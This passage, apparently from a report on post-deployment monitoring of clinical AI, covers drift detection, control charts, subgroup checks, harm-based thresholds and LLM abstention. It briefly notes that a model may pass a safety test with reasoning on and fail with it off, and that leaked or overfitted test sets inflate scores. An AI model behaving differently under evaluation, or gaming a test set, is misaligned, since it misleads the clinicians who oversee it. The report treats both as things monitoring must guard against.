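The radiologists mainly checked reports where the tool and the language models disagreed. This was an efficient way to find mistakes, and it explains part of the low AUROC, since these were the hardest reports. But a bleed that both the tool and the language models missed would appear as agreement, and the radiologists checked only a few reports where the two agreed. If they had reviewed a random sample of these, with a known chance of selection, the team could have weighted the two groups and corrected the tool's score for all 29,766 scans.

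## Detecting drift with repeated tests and control charts

Expert labels are the most direct evidence of whether the live model is still accurate, but they take weeks to collect. For faster checks, the hospital can also run a fixed set of stored cases through the software to see whether the answers change, and watch live inputs and outputs for unusual patterns without labelling them.

### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

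Rerunning the set of stored messages can expose a change in the software, but it gives no information about new patients, new drugs or new ways of writing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building such a set from core tasks and past failures. Staff should rerun it after any change to the model, the prompt or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major updates to the document library. They should look for new factual errors or weaker refusals, not different wording.

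Vendors can change a model without notice, so hospitals should also rerun the set on a schedule. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for commercial chatbots that reruns its full test suite every day to catch drift within 24 hours. Daily testing needs a firm alarm limit because a language model's answers vary by chance. In the earlier example, two runs of the invented hospital's 200 stored messages on the same day differed on 6 flags. The hospital should confirm with ten or more pairs of runs that 6 is the usual number. If it is, an alarm limit of 13 differences will be reached by chance on about 0.9% of days, or roughly three times a year. That rate is acceptable because staff can rerun the set the same afternoon at almost no cost.

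The limit also determines what the check will miss. If a real change doubled the usual number of differences to 12, the count would still stay below 13 on 58% of days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests for changes in tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, reports how large a drift could have gone undetected each time it finds none. The paper also warns that a model may pass a safety test with its reasoning switched on and fail with it off, so the stored set should run with the same settings as the nurses' system.

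*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions by the share of stored cases whose type of outcome changes, for example from answering to passing the case to a person. If 12 of 200 cases change, the share is 6%, and those 12 are the ones to read. The measure would miss a draft reply that recommends 50 mg instead of 5 mg, because both are answers, so someone also has to score whether the answers are correct.

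A single failed case is weak evidence of drift. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change in the vendor's infrastructure. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure equally well.

Cheaper tests with no medical content can also detect that a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses inputs for which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. Most inputs always produce the same first token at a temperature of zero, but these produce sometimes one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the weights can shift the split. The researchers send random inputs three times each, keep those that get different answers, and record the usual split. For most of the commercial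 services they tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. An input that still splits evenly would give the same token ten times in a row only about once in 500 times, so such a run suggests that the model has changed. They tried the method on 131 services, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also need no inside access. Because the inputs are so sensitive, an alarm is not evidence that the assistant's medical answers have become worse, but it is a good reason to run the 200 stored messages early.

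The stored set should be private. If its contents leak into a vendor's training data, or staff keep adjusting the prompt until every stored case passes, scores will rise without any benefit to patients. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adding new cases periodically for this reason. But a hospital that replaced every case would lose its baseline, so it could keep 150 cases permanently and replace the other 50 each quarter.

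### Watching inputs and outputs without labels

For the message assistant, useful inputs to track include message length, language and the share of messages with attachments. Useful outputs include the average score and the number of flags, refusals and replies the software cannot read. A portal fault that cuts messages off after 500 characters would show up in the message lengths within a day.

The number of flags can also reveal a change in the patients. The winter virus that doubles urgent messages from 100 to 200 would raise the monthly number of flags from 300 to about 380. A count of 300 typically varies by about 17 either way by chance, so the hospital would notice the increase within weeks, perhaps before experts had labelled any messages. However, a prompt edit that made the assistant raise all its scores could produce the same count. The hospital would need labels to tell the two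 apart, because the probabilities are too low during the outbreak and too high after the edit.

Such signals vary in importance, as two cases from conventional risk models show. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic and was then temporarily out of use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to choose patients with chronic conditions for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test, caused by a new test kit. The account implies that the shift mattered little because the model gave that test little weight.

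Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the relation between label-free signals and actual performance highly unpredictable. Some faults also don't change these signals at all. For example, if the clinic decides that messages about a new drug need same-day review, the messages and scores will look the same as before, but the assistant will miss more urgent cases.

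### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

Reviewers can use labels to determine whether the assistant is still accurate, but testing them every month creates a statistical problem. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose reviewers label 200 messages a month, and the assistant gave each one a 5% chance of being urgent. If the assistant is still calibrated, about 10 will be urgent. If the odds of urgency have doubled from 1:19 to 2:19, the true risk is 9.5% and about 19 will be urgent.

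Suppose staff raise an alarm when 16 or more are urgent. Chance alone would trigger this alarm in 4.4% of months, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 42% over a year and 66% over two. If the hospital ran similar tests on five unrelated measures, the probability over one year would be 93%.

Retesting every month on all the data since launch still lets false alarms accumulate. Ten such tests, each with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance keeps growing with further tests.

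False alarms take up staff time and can also worsen a model's calibration if they prompt unnecessary updates. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a simulation in which the patient population did not change. Every updating method left calibration further from ideal than no updating did, because the updates followed chance variation.

### Audits, sliding windows and moving curves

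The monthly test above is a fixed-interval audit. If the odds double at the start of a month, the test has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm at the end of that month. It needs about 250 labelled messages on average to detect the change.

A sliding window pools recent data, which helps detect small changes but delays the detection of sudden ones. Suppose the hospital tests the last three months together and raises an alarm at 40 urgent messages out of 600. If the odds rise by half, this test has about a 75% chance of detecting the change once all three months come after it, compared with 39% for a test of a single month. If the odds double, the three-month test has only a 46% chance of raising an alarm after the first month, because two thirds of its messages predate the change.

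In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used a sliding window on the records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients from 12 New York hospitals. Their models predicted 28-day survival, which rose from 77% in the earlier data to 89% in the later data. Monitoring discrimination alone would have missed most of the deterioration in their main model when it was left unchanged. Its AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, but its integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted probabilities and a smoothed curve of observed ones, rose from 0.047 to 0.119.

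The researchers calculated the index over 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and recalibrated whenever the index exceeded 0.03. This reduced the average gap in the later data to 0.016. Correcting only the intercept reduced it almost as much, to 0.021.

The overlap between windows delays the alarm. If a well-calibrated model suddenly became wrong by 8 percentage points for every new patient, the window would show a gap of about 2 points after 500 patients and 4 after 1,000, so the gap would not exceed the limit until the second check. The hospital would also have to wait 28 days for each outcome.

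A limit of 0.03 suited an outcome that affected more than a tenth of patients, but it may not suit a rarer one. Suppose the message assistant scores 300 messages at 30%, 50 at 7% and 1,650 at 0.4%. If the odds doubled for all of them, the average gap would be 0.029, which is too small to trigger a response at a hospital that had copied the 0.03 limit.

Some methods gradually reduce the weight of old data instead of dropping it all at once. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) cites a study with a forgetting factor of 0.99, which multiplies the weight of older data by 0.99 at each step, so the weight halves after 69 steps.

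Dynamic calibration curves, which also adapt gradually, grew out of the nine-year study of kidney-injury models mentioned earlier. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* that hospitals should respond to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or biannual updates. In *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis then developed a curve whose intercept and slope shift slightly with each new outcome, so it always describes recent performance.

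A second algorithm, Adwin (adaptive windowing), tracks the gap between the model's probabilities and the current curve. It splits the recent record into an older and a newer part at many points, and raises an alarm when the newer part's average error is higher by more than chance would explain. Staff can then use the newer cases to recalibrate the model. Adwin doesn't need a window length chosen in advance, but someone still has to choose how fast the curve moves and how sensitive the alarm is.

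### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small pieces of evidence from individual cases. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and medical statisticians later adapted it to surgical results. For each labelled case, the chart compares how likely the outcome was if the stated probability is right with how likely it was if the odds have changed by an amount worth detecting quickly.

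For a doubling of the odds, a stated probability *p* becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The step for each case is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

- If the event occurs, W = ln(2 / (1 + *p*)).
- If it does not occur, W = −ln(1 + *p*).

At a stated 5%, an urgent message adds ln(2/1.05) = 0.644, and a non-urgent one subtracts ln(1.05) = 0.049. The running sum cannot fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

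If calibration holds, the average step is 0.05 × 0.644 − 0.95 × 0.049 = −0.014, so the sum tends to fall back to zero. If the odds have doubled, the average step is 0.095 × 0.644 − 0.905 × 0.049 = +0.017, so the sum tends to rise, by about 3.4 over 200 messages. Without the floor at zero, a long period of good calibration would leave the sum far below zero, and a new fault would take a long time to bring it back up.

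The hospital chooses the alarm limit by simulation:

1. Take a long series of stated probabilities like those the assistant produces.
2. Invent an outcome for each one by chance, using the stated probability itself, so that calibration is perfect.
3. Run the chart until the sum crosses a trial limit, and note how many cases that took.
4. Repeat several thousand times and average the results to find how often false alarms occur.
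5. Raise or lower the limit until that rate is acceptable, then repeat the simulation with doubled odds to find the detection delay.

For messages that all score 5%, with 200 labels a month, the procedure gives approximately these results:

| Alarm limit | Average gap between false alarms | Labelled messages needed to detect doubled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 messages (7 months) | 130 |
| 4 | 4,500 messages (22 months) | 190 |
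| 5 | 13,000 messages (over 5 years) | 245 |

Raising the limit by one point cuts false alarms to about a third and delays detection by just under 60 messages. A limit of 4 gives about as many false alarms as the monthly audit but detects the change after 190 messages instead of 250. The advantage shrinks for changes smaller than the one the chart is designed for. If the odds rise by only half, both methods take more than two months to detect the change.

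The size of each step depends on the message's score. A message scored at 30% adds 0.431 if urgent and subtracts 0.262 if not, while one scored at 0.4% subtracts only 0.004 if not urgent. A sample that favours higher scores therefore provides more evidence per label. The risk-weighted sample from the previous section provides about twice as much evidence of a general doubling as a simple random sample of 200. The sample needs no reweighting here, provided reviewers selected messages only by score, because each step already accounts for the score.

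*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) extends the surgical chart to calibration in general. Besides a rise or fall in the odds, the extended charts can detect probabilities that have become too extreme (a calibration slope below 1) or not extreme enough (a slope above 1). A hospital would need a separate chart for each direction.

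They also replaced the fixed limit with one that adjusts to the scores. At each step, the software simulates 5,000 sets of outcomes from the current probabilities and uses them to update 5,000 simulated sums. It sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these sums, such as 0.5%, exceed it. The software then discards the sums above the limit and continues from the rest. This keeps the false-alarm rate steady even when the number of high scores varies widely from week to week.

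In the simulations, the charts ran for 205 to 234 steps on average before a false alarm, close to the 200 expected from a 0.5% rate. With one case per step, the chart detected doubled odds after 37 cases on average and halved odds after 38. Those delays are much shorter than the invented hospital's, partly because false alarms were far more frequent. The simulated probabilities were also spread evenly from 0 to 1, which provides more evidence per case than when events are rare.

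### Tests that stay valid at every look

Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check the results. One version uses the same steps as the CUSUM but never resets the sum to zero. It works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the odds have doubled, on terms that are fair if calibration holds. If calibration does hold, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, so raising an alarm at 20 dollars keeps the chance of ever raising a false one within that limit.

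The test is slow to detect drift after a long period of good calibration, because the gambler has lost nearly all the money by then. If the odds double on the day of launch, the test needs about 190 labelled messages to detect the change. If they double after a year of good calibration, it needs about 2,150, or nearly 11 months of labels.

| Method | False alarms if nothing changes | Labelled messages needed after the odds double |
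|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit, alarm at 16 of 200 | One about every 22 months | 250 |
| Three-month window, alarm at 40 of 600 | About 4% of monthly checks, often several in a row | 330 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4 | One about every 22 months | 190 |
| Anytime-valid test started at launch, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 190 at launch, 2,150 after a good year |

The table assumes that the change happens at the start of a month. A change in the middle of a month would delay the audit further.

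Starting a new bet every month removes most of the delay but gives up the lifetime guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses both designs to monitor models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. One of its restarted tests runs for an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm if the model's slope stays constant. Restarting is usually the better choice for a tool that a hospital expects to use for years. The lifetime guarantee suits a question with a clear start and end, such as whether a new version is worse during its first three months.

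Xu's work also helps with a problem the winter virus creates. When interest rates fall, many more homeowners repay early, but the model may still rank them as well as before. Xu therefore tests how many loans were repaid separately from which ones were repaid. One test takes the month's total as given and checks only whether the repaid loans were those with high scores. When testing started in January 2016, the test for the overall level crossed its limit in January 2018. The fixed-start test for a weakened link between scores and outcomes had not crossed its limit by August 2025, although a restarted test detected some weakening in the model that nobody had retrained. For the message assistant, an alarm for the level alone would suggest an outbreak or a general shift in scores, while an alarm for the link would suggest that the assistant has become worse at recognising urgent messages.

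Monthly AUROC figures can mislead even with far more data than a hospital has. Xu tracked 20,000 loans a month. With no change in the link between scores and outcomes, chance and the changing mix of loans could reproduce 78% of the month-to-month variance in the regularly retrained model's AUROC between 2004 and 2015, so a manager who investigated every dip would have wasted most of the effort.

### Drift in one group of patients

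Suppose one message in ten is in Spanish, and the odds double only for those messages. The overall CUSUM chart would hardly change, because its average step would still be negative, at −0.011. A separate chart for Spanish messages would work, but a random sample of 200 includes only about 20 of them, so detection would take more than nine months. If the hospital labelled 100 Spanish messages a month, detection would take about two months.

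Charts for groups that don't overlap divide the labelled messages among them, so ten such charts together raise false alarms about as often as one chart for everyone. False alarms become more frequent when each message goes into several sets of charts, for example by language, sex, age and department. Those four sets would together raise a false alarm about every five or six months instead of every 22 months.

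The longest study of this problem is by Davis and colleagues, who examined fairness between groups. They trained models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The dataset covered 1.74 million operations. They also maintained a second version of each model, using dynamic calibration curves and Adwin to decide when to recalibrate it. Over ten years, they recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

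The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap. The same model's calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women, which brought the two groups closer together. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and in later years the recalibrated model had a larger gap between the sexes than the model without updates. This is probably because men had 91% of the operations, so the overall curve mostly described men.

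Recalibration can still be the right choice, since a narrow gap is no benefit if it comes from worse predictions for men, but a hospital should check each group before and after an update. The study was exploratory, and the researchers tested many trends without correcting for their number, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. Women had about 3,700 operations a quarter, which means about 37 deaths at the overall death rate of 1%, and chance could easily move that count by 12 in either direction. The researchers also had too few cases to compare racial groups other than Black and White patients.

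These checks require someone to name the groups in advance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test that can detect a badly calibrated group nobody has named. On part of the labelled data, they train several models to predict where the risk model's errors will be largest. They sort the remaining cases by predicted error, largest first, and add up the actual errors in that order, giving more weight to cases with larger predicted errors. If a badly calibrated group exists, the sum climbs steeply at first and then levels off or falls. They compare its peak with the peaks in simulated data where the stated probabilities are correct, apart from any error the hospital has decided to tolerate. On a model that predicts death, the test had more than twice the power of existing methods. A hospital could run it on the message assistant once or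 twice a year, using details such as language, age and message length.

### What has been tried on language models

Researchers have tried probes and reruns of fixed cases on language models, but the evidence for monitoring inputs and for the statistical charts comes from other kinds of model.

| Check | Tried on | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for a changed model | 131 hosted language-model services | Chauvin and colleagues |
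| Daily rerun of a test suite | Commercial chatbots | *PRISM* |
| Monitoring of inputs | Hospitalisation risk model | *A global log for medical AI* |
| Sliding window | COVID-19 survival models | Levy and colleagues |
| Dynamic calibration curves | Surgical risk models | Davis and colleagues |
| Calibration CUSUM | Simulated data and photographs | Franck and colleagues |
| Anytime-valid tests | Mortgage models | Xu |

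The closest clinical example for language models is still the heart-disease trial in which researchers ran the same 321 telephone transcripts through GPT-4 on three dates. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes only a theoretical framework, which treats monitoring after launch as a control chart with an alarm limit chosen to control false alarms. Practical experience is limited even for clinical AI in general. Of the 39 sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, only 9 described methods that someone had tested or used in a clinic.

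*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes an intensive-care platform in which conventional models estimate the risk of deterioration and a language model writes an explanation of each alert. A rolling calibration check triggers recalibration of the risk estimate. A filter checks the language model's text for factual grounding, but no prospective study has yet tested the text's quality.

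The charts should still work for the message assistant, because a CUSUM needs only a stated probability and an outcome, whether the probability came from a language model or a formula. It does assume that the outcomes are independent given those probabilities. Ten messages from one family with the same virus provide less evidence than ten unrelated messages, so the hospital should count such a cluster once. After a change of model or prompt, staff should restart the chart at zero, since the old evidence concerns a different system.

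Discharge summaries have no stated probability, but the hospital can chart their errors against the usual rate. If 1% of summaries normally omit an important fact, each omission adds 0.683 to a running score and each clean summary subtracts 0.010. If the chart signals when the score reaches 4, it would need about 850 reviewed summaries to detect a doubling. Pooling errors across similar tasks, as discussed earlier, would provide that many reviewed outputs sooner.

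### How often to check

How often a hospital should check the model depends on how many labelled cases it can collect, how much harm a fault would do between checks, and how quickly a fault is likely to develop.

Auditing more often does not add evidence if the total number of labels stays the same. If the invented hospital split its monthly audit into four weekly ones, each would have 50 labelled messages, with about 2.5 urgent ones expected normally and 4.8 if the odds doubled. Those counts are too close for any sensible limit to separate reliably. A CUSUM avoids the choice of how often to audit because staff can update it whenever a label arrives. But a small clinic with 50 messages a month would still need almost four months to collect the necessary 190 labels, even if it labelled every message.

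For conventional models, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that recalibration with frequent updates worked best. It advises choosing a strategy according to the sample size, event rate and available resources. The exact batch size may matter less, since Jenkins and colleagues describe a study that found little difference between updating after every 250, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases.

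How quickly a hospital needs to find a fault depends on how much harm the fault does in the meantime. Suppose a fault cuts the assistant's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, so that it misses 20 more urgent messages a month. If the hospital will accept at most 10 extra misses, it has half a month to find the fault. If it labeled 100 randomly chosen unflagged messages in that time, it would find on average 0.6 missed urgent messages without the fault and 1.7 with it, which is too small a difference to detect. The hospital would therefore need to label many more messages or rely on faster checks for sudden faults.

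A vendor's update can change the assistant overnight, an outbreak takes weeks, and a change in the patient population may take years. The invented hospital could use this schedule:

| Check | When | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 stored messages | Daily, and before any planned change goes live | Vendor updates, prompt edits |
| Message lengths, unreadable replies, refusals | Daily | Portal and software faults |
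| Number of flags and average score | Weekly | Outbreaks, shifts in scoring |
| CUSUM on 200 labelled messages a month | At every new label | Lost calibration |
| Charts for Spanish messages and other chosen groups | At every new label, with extra sampling | Drift in one group |
| Stored cases affected by a new guideline | In the week it takes effect | Outdated answers |

In the first month after a launch or version change, the hospital should label more messages, perhaps 400 instead of 200. Faults are more likely then, and doubling the labels would roughly halve the time to find one.

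## Setting safety thresholds for outputs that affect treatment

A hospital with up-to-date calibration checks knows roughly what a stated 5% means, but it still has to decide what staff should do with a message that scores 5%. The decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on what the output triggers.

### Deriving the threshold from harms

Let L_miss be the harm of leaving an urgent message until later, and L_false the cost of a same-day review that the patient did not need. If a message has probability *p* of being urgent, leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × L_miss, and reviewing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × L_false. Reviewing is the better choice when

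p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The invented hospital's threshold of 10% therefore implies that a missed urgent message is 9 times as bad as a needless review. Suppose the nurses, doctors and patient representatives agree that it is 19 times as bad. The threshold then falls to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

L_miss should include only the harm that a prompt review would prevent. If an illness would take the same course whether a nurse read the message today or tomorrow, missing it adds nothing to L_miss. L_false includes the value of whatever else the nurse would have done with the time, so it is higher on a busy day.

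Some researchers state a harm ratio. In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022) built a conventional model on records from six Dutch hospitals. They judged that detecting a deteriorating patient early was at least four times as important as avoiding a false alarm. This implies a threshold of 20% or lower, so they assessed the model's usefulness only in that range.

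Others choose a threshold with a statistical formula that ignores harm. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an online tool that predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, will develop large bulges in the arteries of the heart. The tool uses the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). For a well-calibrated model, that threshold is close to the share of patients who develop the bulges, which was 2.4% at the hospital in Suzhou and 9.7% at the one in Fuzhou. Applied separately at each hospital, the formula would weight a missed case 41 times as heavily as a false alarm in Suzhou but only 9 times as heavily in Fuzhou, although the bulges are equally dangerous in both cities.

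### What drift does to the threshold

A harm-based threshold works only if the model's predicted probabilities are accurate. Before recalibration, the Kawasaki model predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred, so a 5% threshold would have flagged children whose true risk was well under 1%.

The opposite error, understating the odds of urgency, is more dangerous in a tool that looks for urgent messages. Suppose drift has raised the true log odds of urgency 1 above the stated log odds, so the true odds are 2.7 times the stated odds.

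| Stated probability | True probability |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 5% |
| 5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 23% |

The hospital wanted a nurse to see every message with a true risk of 5% or more, which would now require reviewing every message with a stated probability of 1.9% or more. If it keeps the threshold at a stated 5%, messages with a true risk of up to 12.5% will wait. Lowering the threshold is a reasonable stopgap until the hospital recalibrates the scores.

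### When caution means a higher threshold

Lowering a threshold is cautious only if crossing it sends the case to a person. Suppose the hospital also lets software renew prescriptions without a doctor, and *p* is now the probability that a renewal is appropriate. If a wrong renewal is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to a doctor, then by the same reasoning the software should act alone only when *p* is above 99%.

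| What the output triggers | Mistake to avoid | Assumed harm ratio | Act when | Cautious change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day review by a nurse | An urgent message waits | 19 | Event probability is above 5% | Lower the threshold |
| Renewal without a doctor | A patient gets a harmful drug | 99 | Confidence that renewal is appropriate is above 99% | Raise the threshold |
| Automatic reply that nobody checks | An urgent message gets a standard answer | 999 | Confidence that the message can wait is above 99.9% | Raise the threshold |

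The message assistant would not qualify for the last of these actions. Its lowest scores are about 0.4%, so it is never more than about 99.6% confident that a message can wait.

If drift lowers the true log odds that a renewal is appropriate to 1 below the stated log odds, renewals with a stated confidence of 99% are appropriate 97.3% of the time, and 27 in 1,000 are wrong instead of 10. The software would need a stated confidence of 99.6% to be right 99% of the time.

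Requiring a doctor's approval reduces the harm of a wrong suggestion only as far as doctors catch the mistakes. If they catch half, the harm ratio falls from 99 to about 50, and the threshold falls only from 99% to 98%.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The hospital estimates the true risk at each score from a limited number of labelled cases. Suppose reviewers have labelled 200 messages that scored about 3% and found 6 urgent. The estimate of 3% is below the 5% threshold, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A cautious hospital would compare this upper limit with the threshold and send these messages to a nurse. Once it had labelled 1,000 such messages and found 30 urgent, the upper limit would be about 4%, and the messages could wait.

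For prescription renewals, the cautious choice is to compare the safety threshold with the lower confidence limit of the approval rate, not the estimate itself. If doctors judged 198 of 200 renewals appropriate, the estimate is 99%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is 96.9%. This result does not yet establish that the software can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor's review.

A good objection to such margins is that the threshold already reflects the harm of a miss, and the expected harm of each choice depends only on the best estimate of the risk. A hospital that reviews messages with an estimated risk of 3% therefore uses more of its nurses' time than its own harm ratio justifies.

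A margin is easier to defend when it covers errors that the estimate leaves out, such as drift since reviewers labelled the cases. The hospital can then base the margin's size on the errors that monitoring would miss. The CUSUM chart described earlier needs about 190 labelled messages, or nearly a month, to detect a doubling of the odds. During that month, a message with a stated risk of 5% could have a true risk of 9.5%. If the hospital wants every message with a true risk of 5% to reach a nurse during that period too, it needs a threshold of 2.6%. Faster monitoring would allow a smaller margin.

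### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether a tool is worth using at a given threshold *t*. It gives credit for each true positive and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the harm ratio:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a 5% threshold, the weight is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. Suppose a rival tool catches 90 of the 100 urgent messages and raises 300 false alerts. Its net benefit is 90/2,000 − (300/2,000) × 1/19 = 0.037. Over 2,000 messages, that equals catching 74 urgent messages with no false alerts.

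| Policy | Urgent messages caught | Needless reviews | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing the same day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything the same day | 100 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Rival tool | 90 | 300 | 0.037 |
| Live model, flagging at 10% | 90 | 210 | 0.039 |
| Live model, flagging at 5% | 98 | 252 | 0.042 |

Reviewing every message has a net benefit of 0 at the 5% threshold because 5% of all messages are urgent. The last row adds the 50 messages that score about 7%, eight of which are urgent. Flagging them raises the net benefit, so the hospital should lower the threshold to 5%, in line with its new harm ratio.

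The same arithmetic shows when to stop reviewing messages. Reviewing the remaining 1,650 would catch two more urgent ones but add 1,648 needless reviews. This would be worthwhile only if missing an urgent message were more than 824 times as bad as a needless review.

When people disagree about the harm ratio, analysts can calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds and plot it as a decision curve. The recalibrated Kawasaki model had a higher net benefit than either treating every child or treating none at thresholds from 1% to 28%. Above 28%, a doctor would have done no worse by ignoring the model. Smit and colleagues found that their model had a higher net benefit than two widely used early warning scores at the thresholds they considered relevant.

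Net benefit assumes that every false alert is equally harmful, which stops being true when staff receive too many of them. Calculating it for a live model also requires labels that treatment has not altered.

### Abstention, and whether models obey the stated rule

A system that can abstain passes a case to a person when its confidence in its answer is too low. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 95%, and that confidence is well calibrated, no more than 5% of the answers it gives should be wrong. The hospital can enforce the threshold in the software around the model, or write it into the prompt and rely on the model to apply it.

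Writing the threshold into the prompt is simple but unreliable, at least in small models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) reports tests of 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points.

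Adding one line to the prompt affected abstention far more than changing the threshold did. When the models were instructed to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention at the 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A hospital that saw 91% abstention might think the model was applying the threshold strictly, when it was responding to the wording.

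The models' uncertainty about their own answers does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, and they still barely applied the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied it better when given the probability, but their abstention on their own answers rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

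None of the questions were clinical, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these results do not show how the best commercial models behave. Moon cites an earlier case study in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstained. A hospital can test its own system by running the stored messages with several thresholds in the prompt. As the threshold rises, the system should answer fewer messages and never answer one it declined at a lower threshold.

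Enforcing the threshold in software ensures that a stricter threshold never produces more answers. When Moon enforced thresholds this way using recalibrated confidence, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method still needed suitable labels. When Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of questions and applied it to another, which emphasises obscure facts, the 75% threshold allowed so many wrong answers that always abstaining would have scored better. The same could happen at a hospital whose new patients differ from those it used for recalibration.

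Training a model to abstain may not be safer. Moon trained one to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it answered about 1% of questions. When Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words, it answered 93% to 94%. Hospitals add such instructions for unrelated reasons, such as the earlier 100-word limit on handover summaries. They should therefore retest abstention after every prompt edit.

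Abstention is useful only if it withholds mostly wrong answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making a model guess after each abstention. The paper also tested its own prompt, also called I-CALM, which asks for a confidence score, states the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on factual questions.

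| Rule | Questions answered | Answers given that were wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The plain instruction gave the lowest error rate but also suppressed more than half of the right answers. With the same instruction, a small Llama model answered almost nothing. I-CALM did slightly worse than a simple confidence threshold on GPT-5 mini, but on average across three models it was better at singling out wrong answers. A hospital can also force the model to guess during a silent evaluation, because nobody will act on the guess.

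A model's confidence can guide abstention only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On the hardest of three sets of medical image questions, Senoglu and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 for every method they tried, so abstaining on the least confident answers would have worked about as well as abstaining at random.

### More accurate systems can make more dangerous mistakes

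Choosing the most accurate system may not avoid these problems. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (May 2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers called an error dangerously overconfident if the model chose one of these options and its repeated answers had an agreement score of at least 0.80.

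| Information given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search produced more right answers than the single search, but also more high-risk errors and more errors that were dangerously overconfident. The difference in high-risk errors is 0.7 points on 200 questions, so it may be due to chance. Accuracy and safety improved together in the paper's other comparisons, so its title is a little too strong. The increase in overconfident errors is more worrying, because an abstention rule would not catch them. About two thirds of the high-risk errors had an agreement score of at least 0.80 with no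 search, compared with more than three quarters with the multi-step search.

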